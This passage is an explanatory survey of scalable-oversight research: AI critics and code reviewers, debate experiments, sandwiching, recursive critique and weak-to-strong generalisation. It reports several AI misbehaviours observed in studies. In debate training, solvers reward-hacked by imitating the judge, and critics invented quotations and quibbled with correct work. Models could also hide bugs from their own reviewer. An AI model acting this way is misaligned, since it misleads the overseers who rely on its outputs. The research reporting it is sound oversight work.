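One program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", so it checked that the file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder whose name starts the same way, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. Someone who has read this critique can confirm it by looking at one line of code. In the same review, CriticGPT overstated the severity of other problems.

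The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a labeller had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second labeller rated "flawless" answers about as poorly only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, so the critic does not quadruple the number of flaws found overall.

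### Catching more bugs and inventing more

The more problems a critic lists, the more likely it is to include the real one, but also the more likely it is to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues built a search that lets developers choose the balance. The critic writes 28 versions of its critique, with the search repeatedly forcing it to quote another part of the program and comment on it. The version with the highest total wins:

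total = reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4 (invented figures). With λ at 0.1, the short critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training labels, because they would have had to repeat the whole data collection for each setting to find out.

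Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT did better on this trade-off. The contractor started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and most often kept or deleted them, less often rewording them or adding new ones. The teams missed fewer serious problems than contractors working alone. Their critiques covered about as much as CriticGPT's alone and included fewer invented or trivial problems, though still more than those of contractors working alone.

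But training depends on whether the judge picks the better output. McAleese and colleagues tested this by giving contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two programs correctly solved a difficult competition problem, without running either. An early critic raised their accuracy slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. In his talk, Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". This may be because the researchers had generated many programs to find a pair that was hard to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

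### Code reviewers in use at AI laboratories

By late 2025, OpenAI had a model reviewing every pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) in its internal code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer, which can read the whole codebase and run code, whereas CriticGPT saw only short programs. In the paper's tests with GPT-5, the reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms with this access than without it.

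They decided that avoiding false alarms mattered more than catching every bug, since developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 120 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 (invented figures). A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 60 − 15 − 10 = 35 minutes on average. At 20%, the result is 24 − 15 − 16 = −7, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. During training, no developer has to read the comments, so Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more errors.

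Within OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that they often find the comments useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a developer may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that the company uses on nearly all its pull requests. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, try to confirm them, and rank them by severity. An average review takes around 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% of reviews found issues, with an average of 7.5.

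Engineers marked under 1% of the findings as incorrect, but they may not have checked or marked every finding, so the true share of incorrect findings could be higher. The company has not published how often engineers changed their code in response. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports a harder test, in which Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that its reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release.

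### Problems with relying on critics

A critic's invented flaws do the most damage when nobody checks them. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewing model could not run the code. It returned either the original program or its own edited version, which hidden tests then checked.

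| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it broke more than four for each one it fixed. A person reading Codex's objections might have rejected some of them, so the result is stronger evidence against automatic corrections than against critiques for a human judge. The gains from review may come partly from the reviewer solving the problem again instead of finding a flaw in the draft.

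Trivial complaints take up the judge's time even when they are true. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with those by human reviewers. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions the human reviewers made. About 40% of the many other issues it raised were meaningful. Its reviews could therefore supplement human review, but someone would have to separate the meaningful issues from the rest.

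A judge may also stop looking for flaws that the critic did not mention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with inserted problems. The developers had no help in some reviews, started from a GPT-4 review in others, and started from a review listing every inserted problem in the rest. The researchers told them that this last kind of review was automatic.

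In a small study, Tufano and colleagues recorded how developers reviewed code with and without an existing review to start from. Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. Those given a review concentrated on the lines it mentioned, even when the review was complete, while those without one commented on a much wider range of places. Developers who started from GPT-4's review found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. Neither GPT-4's review nor the complete one saved time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

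The same risk exists at the laboratories. According to an article by O'Reilly, a technical publisher, the human who reviews code alongside Anthropic's tool skims most pull requests for design mistakes and obvious problems, and assumes that someone has already checked whether the code works. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic intends the tool to support human reviewers, and the tool cannot approve a change on its own. But a person who only skims a change before approving it provides a much weaker check.

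A critic may also share the writer's blind spots, especially if both are the same model. However, Xiang and colleagues' results give little evidence that a different model is needed. In the table above, Claude did not improve its own programs overall, but only 10 of them were wrong to begin with, and Codex also fixed just 3 of those. Of Codex's 33 wrong programs, Codex fixed 21 and Claude fixed 26. The reviewer's skill and the difficulty of the remaining errors could explain most of these results.

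OpenAI's reviewer and its code writer are also the same model. Pull request authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments when Codex had written the whole pull request, and after 53% when a human had written it. The reviewer found known bugs less reliably in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but they watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. A falling rate of comments could mean either that the code is improving or that its bugs are better hidden.

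### Critiques of critiques

Checking a critique can be slow. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that she had several times thought a comment on her code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. If critiques become too hard for people to check, another critic could help check them. Saunders and colleagues (2022) suggested training "critiquers of critiquers".

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each further level of critique is easier to judge. Their 32 university-educated participants answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. At the lowest level, they answered a question directly. At the next, they read two other people's answers and reasoning, wrote a critique and chose an answer. At the level above that, they read two critiques as well as the original answers, and so on.

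| Level | School mathematics | English reading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 66.3% | 49.1% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 58.1% |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| One level higher | 93.8% | 67.2% |

Higher levels also use more people's work, so the researchers compared them with majority votes that took a similar total effort. A critique of critiques scored 90.6% in mathematics and 60.9% in English, against 86.6% and 60.8% for a vote among critiques. With only 64 questions per subject, the advantage amounts to between two and three questions in mathematics and almost nothing in English.

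The researchers then gave people answers and critiques from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, on questions too hard for most participants. On difficult mathematics, participants scored 43.8% alone, 68.8% after reading two answers from the larger model, 70.3% with the model's critiques as well, and 65.6% with another level of critiques. On a harder English test, the corresponding scores were 34.4%, 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9%. The model's answers helped a great deal, but adding critiques had no consistent effect.

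Models gained little from judging their own critiques in this way. In a test on harder questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters chose correctly between one right and one wrong answer 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it reached the right one in 1.1% of cases. These models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But a critic that accepts whatever two answers agree on cannot correct an error they share, and adding another critic that does the same would not help.

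## Assistants and debaters for judges who lack the knowledge

A critique helps a judge only if the judge can confirm it. Most people can look up a figure in a newspaper article, but someone without medical training can't easily confirm that a model has recommended the wrong drug. Such a judge could question the model at length or listen to two models argue about the answer. Either method might help or mislead the judge, so researchers need a way to tell which has happened.

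### Sandwiching

The usual test is sandwiching, which Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using the form of help the researchers want to test. They may not consult the experts or read what experts have written. At the end, the experts grade the result.

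Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The non-experts, who can't consult a doctor or the medical literature, try to make the model give only sound advice. For instance, they might accept only advice that the model gives consistently when they ask in many ways. Doctors then check whether the advice was good.

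If a model knew more than every expert, nobody could tell whether it had fooled its overseers. A sandwiching test puts non-experts in roughly the position of those overseers, but experts can still catch their mistakes, so researchers can improve a method over several attempts. They aim for a method that non-experts can apply correctly the first time, on many tasks, without correction from experts. A method that passes this test may still not work on models that know more than every expert, since those models may fail in new ways, but a method that fails is unlikely to do better on them.

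### A chat assistant for difficult questions

At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the test. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they did not need experts to grade the results. The non-experts could only chat with the model, not train it.

Half of the experiment used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other half used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading each story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to be helpful. For the QuALITY questions, it could read the whole story.

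| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant did about 10 points better than the model's best result and 18 to 28 points better than people alone. They had learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, some asked the model whether each possible answer was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that it could not repeat itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

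The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY, 88% of the answers with that confidence were correct. A developer who used only these answers as training labels would still train on many mistakes. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to doubt them.

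The experiment was small, with four participants per question set. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who did better alone than the model did, and so could hardly be considered a non-expert. Seeing the correct answer after each question also helped participants work out which strategies succeeded, but real overseers would not have this feedback.

### Debating a story that the judge cannot read

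Participants in that experiment had to think of the right questions themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that gives a second model an incentive to raise them. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks one. If training rewards the debater the judge picks, each debater benefits from exposing the other's false claims.

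In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories. Their debates worked as follows:

1. The judge receives a question and two possible answers, but not the story.
2. Two copies of the same model, both with access to the story, each receive one answer to defend.
3. In each of three rounds, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time. They can see the earlier rounds but not what the other is writing.
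4. A program compares every quotation with the story and marks whether it is genuine. The judge is told to trust only the genuine ones.
5. After the third round, the judge picks an answer.

Suppose a judge must decide whether the pilot in an invented story turned back because she was short of fuel or because her co-pilot fell ill. The debater defending the wrong answer, that she was short of fuel, accurately quotes the sentence "The needle had dropped below half." In the next round, the other debater quotes the sentence after it, "That would get them there and back twice." The judge now knows that the first quotation was misleading, without having read the story.

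Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model defends a single answer and the judge can question it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write 300 words per round, so the judge received about as much text as in a debate.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
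| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% (earlier estimate) | 92.5% |

Guessing between the two answers would be right 50% of the time. Human judges of debates were nearly as accurate as the earlier estimate for people who had read the text, although Khan and colleagues think that estimate is too low for the questions they selected. The verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident covered 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

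In consultancy, a judge has one adviser and nobody to point out what that adviser leaves out. Judges' most common mistake was failing to draw out the important quotations from an adviser defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions a similar 2023 finding by Michael and colleagues, whose human advisers caused many errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. In debates, judges erred mostly when the debater with the correct answer argued poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations.

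Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive with best-of-n sampling, picking the most convincing of up to 16 versions of each argument. The judge's accuracy rose with persuasiveness when the models were debaters and fell when they were advisers. This matters because training would also push models to be more persuasive.

These debates depended on the program that checked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

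### When nothing is hidden from the judge

The judges in these debates lacked only information, but a judge may also have the full problem and be unable to solve it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations at Google DeepMind with nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models served as judges.

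Debate beat an adviser with a randomly assigned answer on every type of task. It did not reliably beat having no help:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better than no help | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

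The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate again gave no clear advantage (p = 0.11). Where there was an article, every judge did best by reading it directly. Much of debate's benefit in the earlier experiment therefore probably came from giving the judge evidence rather than helping the judge reason. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges also lacked practice at judging, since developers mostly train models to answer questions directly.

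An adviser assigned an answer at random is a weak baseline for debate, because it has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested advisers that defended the answer they would have chosen themselves. On the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was correct 84% of the time, and judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. On the questions with hidden articles, judges were more accurate overall with the adviser alone than with an opponent present. Even so, if judges accept an adviser's mistakes, training on their verdicts would reinforce those mistakes.

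Experiments with people and newer models have given encouraging but modest results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. The 507 participants were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition but did not really change with one adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). Because the debate group started lower, it finished only nine points ahead, and 57.6% is not far above guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

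Results varied more among AI judges. When no one had tried to influence their beliefs beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

### Using debate to decide training rewards

To train a model on its own solutions, a developer needs a judge that can tell whether each one is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate improves such judgments. A strong model solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The comparison condition has no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every label automatically.

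They measured the labels by F1, which they calculated separately for "correct" and "incorrect" and then averaged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the label "correct", precision is the share of approved solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them without checking. The judge is right 70% of the time, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which averages to 0.41.

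| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in average F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong solution the most important kind of error, because rewarding it reinforces flawed reasoning in the model.

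Their explanation is that the critic has to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Neither was true of the last two pairings. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. With only five pairings, the explanation is plausible but not established. The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit, so a single critique would have done almost as well as the full debate.

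*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the labels, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. "Reward hacking" here means exploiting the judge's mistakes, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI rater replaces human labellers. One Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, while a weaker Gemini model judged. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

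Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell because of overoptimisation. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

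The critic did not become especially honest. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length, so the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to quibble with them. It invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, so further rounds may be useful in training even though they did not improve Elasky and colleagues' labels.

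All of this work was on mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when the question has no definite answer.

### Larger gaps between overseer and model

The judges in these experiments were weaker than the models they judged, but not by very much. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates what happens as the gap grows. It measures capability by Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In the ordinary Elo formula, the weaker player's chance of winning is:

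P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

At a gap of 400 points, this is 1/11, or about 9%. In the paper, a gap in general capability translates into a different gap in each kind of oversight, so the chance of success depends on the task. At a general gap of 400, the estimates were:

- 51.7% for debate;
- 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which some players hide their role;
- 10.0% for finding flaws deliberately hidden in code;
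- 9.4% for wargames.

These figures are for a chain of oversight, in which each model that passes as trustworthy goes on to oversee a stronger one. Debate does best by a wide margin but still fails almost half the time at this gap. The figures fall further when the models at the end of the chain are stronger. They come from a theoretical model fitted to games between existing AI systems, so the exact numbers deserve little weight for much more capable systems.

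### Is a true claim easier to defend?

Debate rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Training debaters to win should make them more truthful if this is right, but will make them better liars if it is wrong.

Khan and colleagues' results support the assumption for questions about stories. Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. In the 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues, every debater also did better with the correct answer, but on tasks where the judge saw everything, the advantage did not clearly grow with persuasiveness. Both teams caution that developers had already trained these models to be honest, so the models may have been bad at defending falsehoods.

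Carro and colleagues found a hint of the opposite when they had panels of AI judges with conflicting beliefs discuss a debate. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone held the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view gave it up 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. This is weak evidence about debaters, because the researchers had told the judges what to believe, and some judges may have followed those instructions more strictly than others.

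A more serious objection is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false claim with an argument of a hundred steps, each of which looks reasonable. One step is wrong, but neither debater can find it. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false, but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument of that length, so the judge cannot tell the flawed argument from the correct one. This makes a false claim harder to refute than to defend, and the problem is likely to be worst on complicated tasks, where the judge most needs help.

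In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied with different rules, called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and so does not have to name the faulty one. In the example, the estimator could give each of the hundred steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without knowing where the mistake is.

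But the same calculation would cast doubt on a sound argument of a hundred steps, so the reply cannot defend every true claim. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the result as an analysis of the conditions under which such debates remain reliable. The result is theoretical, and the experiments with stories, programs and mathematics provide little evidence about it because their debaters exchanged only a few short arguments. Elasky and colleagues likewise say that the objection does not directly apply to the format they tested.

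## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Critiques and debates are meant to improve the labels a judge gives. Developers can also accept imperfect labels and hope that the trained model will do better than its labels. This relies on the model already being able to do the task. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably also tell whether a program does what the user asked. Training then doesn't have to teach it how to judge programs. The labels only have to indicate that this is the ability people want, and labels with many mistakes may be good enough for that.

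Suppose a school pupil labels the training data for a model that marks university mathematics. The pupil could mark university problems, often wrongly. If the model trained on these marks becomes more accurate than the pupil, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. The pupil could instead mark only school problems, correctly but without covering the difficult cases. If the model then marks university problems well too, researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. An informal example is Wu and colleagues' book summariser, which did about as well on whole books after training only on the first part of the tree.

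### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested training on unreliable labels at OpenAI, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, with some mistakes.
2. Train a strong model, the student, on the small model's labels.
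3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong model is right 80% of the time when trained on correct labels, and the student is right 75% of the time. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A student only as accurate as its supervisor scores 0.

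A PGR of 1 means only that the student did as well as it would have with correct labels, and in this example it would still be wrong 20% of the time. The PGR is also unstable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, a random error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

### Results on benchmarks, chess and human preferences

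Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family trained only to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. In nearly every combination, the student did better than its supervisor.

On 22 language benchmarks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student's PGR was about 0.25. The researchers raised this to nearly 0.8 by adding a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. This "confidence loss" slightly worsened results for smaller students.

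On chess puzzles, the PGR was above 0.4 for some pairs of models similar in size but close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Training in stages, with each model labelling puzzles for a somewhat larger one, helped on chess but brought only small improvements on the language benchmarks.

The third task, which comes closest to human feedback, was to train the student as a reward model on the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models. Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Training in stages, through models of intermediate size, made no difference.

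First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Combining this with stopping training at the best point brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that point required the correct labels. The researchers concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models much more capable than people. They could not explain why results were so much worse on this task than on the benchmarks. They measured the reward model's accuracy but did not train a policy against it, so they did not test whether a policy would exploit its errors.

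### Does the student copy its supervisor's mistakes?

The main objection to training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels is that training rewards the student for matching those labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student that matched them perfectly would perform no better than the supervisor, giving a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. The student can't predict the supervisor's random mistakes, but it can learn a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

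Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students copied their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the examples. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.15. The students also agreed with their supervisors too often. If a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student agrees with it 60% of the time. Ordinary students' rate of agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so they must have shared some of its mistakes.

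Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss reduced copying further. In another test, a probe was trained on correct labels to read answers from the strong model's internal activity. It was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read. Training the whole model on correct labels reached 82%.

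Researchers still disagree about why students outperform their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several proposed explanations: the student can represent more than the supervisor, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or training stops before it has learned the supervisor's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) instead uses differences in what the two models know to explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor at 70%. This is possible if each model can answer questions that the other gets wrong.

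Another remedy is to remove doubtful labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate predictor on the supervisor's internal activity to estimate which of its labels are correct, and gives the student only the labels the predictor rates as trustworthy. To train such a predictor for a human supervisor, developers would need another source of information about the person's likely mistakes.

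### Why a small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they can predict what people will say, including their mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that a future model may copy human supervisors more easily than the students copied small models, which would make the experimental results too optimistic.

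The strong models had also been trained on human discussions of many of the test subjects, very probably including simple science questions like those in one of the benchmarks. If a model can do something better than any person, nobody has written down examples of it, and the ability may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues have some evidence that weak supervision can still work without such examples. They used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise a stronger image model that had been pretrained without category labels, and the stronger model still did much better than AlexNet.

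The supervisor's role was also simpler than a person's role in RLHF. The small model labelled a fixed set of examples that the student could not influence. In RLHF, the policy writes the outputs that people judge, so it can learn to make its mistakes more convincing. Burns and colleagues propose checking their results with human supervisors, for example by having schoolchildren aged eight or nine label examples for the strongest available models.

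### Correct labels for easy examples only

Labelling only easy examples avoids teaching the student wrong answers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested this on four sets of questions, ranging from science for eight-year-olds to university-level science, mathematics and general-knowledge trivia. It measured difficulty in seven ways, six of them human-based, such as the school year a question was meant for. Open models with up to 70 billion parameters often did relatively well on hard questions after training on easy ones, and sometimes did as well as models trained on hard ones. Hard questions also take more resources to label and are mislabelled more often, so the study concludes that collecting easy training data can be the better choice even for a developer who cares only about performance on hard questions.

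The transfer is not always complete. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on easy problems, hard problems or both. Training on both gave the best accuracy across all the test problems, and performance dropped when the model was trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, or the reverse. With reinforcement learning, training on hard problems alone did much worse than training on easy ones alone.

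Researchers could measure the transfer because all of these problems have known answers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cautions that its conclusions may not extend to subjects where reliable labels are hard to obtain. For novels and research plans, judging a hard example may also require a standard that no easy example involves, such as whether a theme develops over 400 pages.

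### Training without any labels

If the model already has the ability, it may not need a supervisor's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label the training examples itself, by searching for a set of labels that fit together. They call the method internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It gives a set of labels D this score:

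U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked correct, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

Suppose a model labels four solutions to school mathematics problems. If the labels match which solutions are correct, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, so P(D) is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4. If the labels follow no pattern, the probabilities might be 0.5 and P(D) about −2.8. The first set scores higher, even though the model was not given labels showing which solutions are correct. Without the count of contradictions, the model could also get a high score by giving every example the same label.

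Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

The researchers then trained models on the finished labels and compared their accuracy with that of models trained on labels from the datasets:

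| Task | Trained on the dataset's labels | Trained on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which chatbot response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

For the chatbot responses, each label in the dataset was one human annotator's judgement, and the test compared the models with the majority view of four people. People are only about 60% accurate at the blog task, so the model did much better than human supervisors could have.

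Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons that the model had labelled itself. They used it to train a chat assistant, which they compared with one trained on Anthropic's own human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the unsupervised assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from a Claude 4 Opus reward model, so they do not directly show which assistant people would prefer.

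The method can only draw out a concept the model already connects with the task. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that contains the word "sun". They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and it did no better than chance at picking the one this person would prefer. The same would happen with any unusual standard a developer wanted a model to apply, unless someone described the standard or gave examples.

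### Tests of the method's limits

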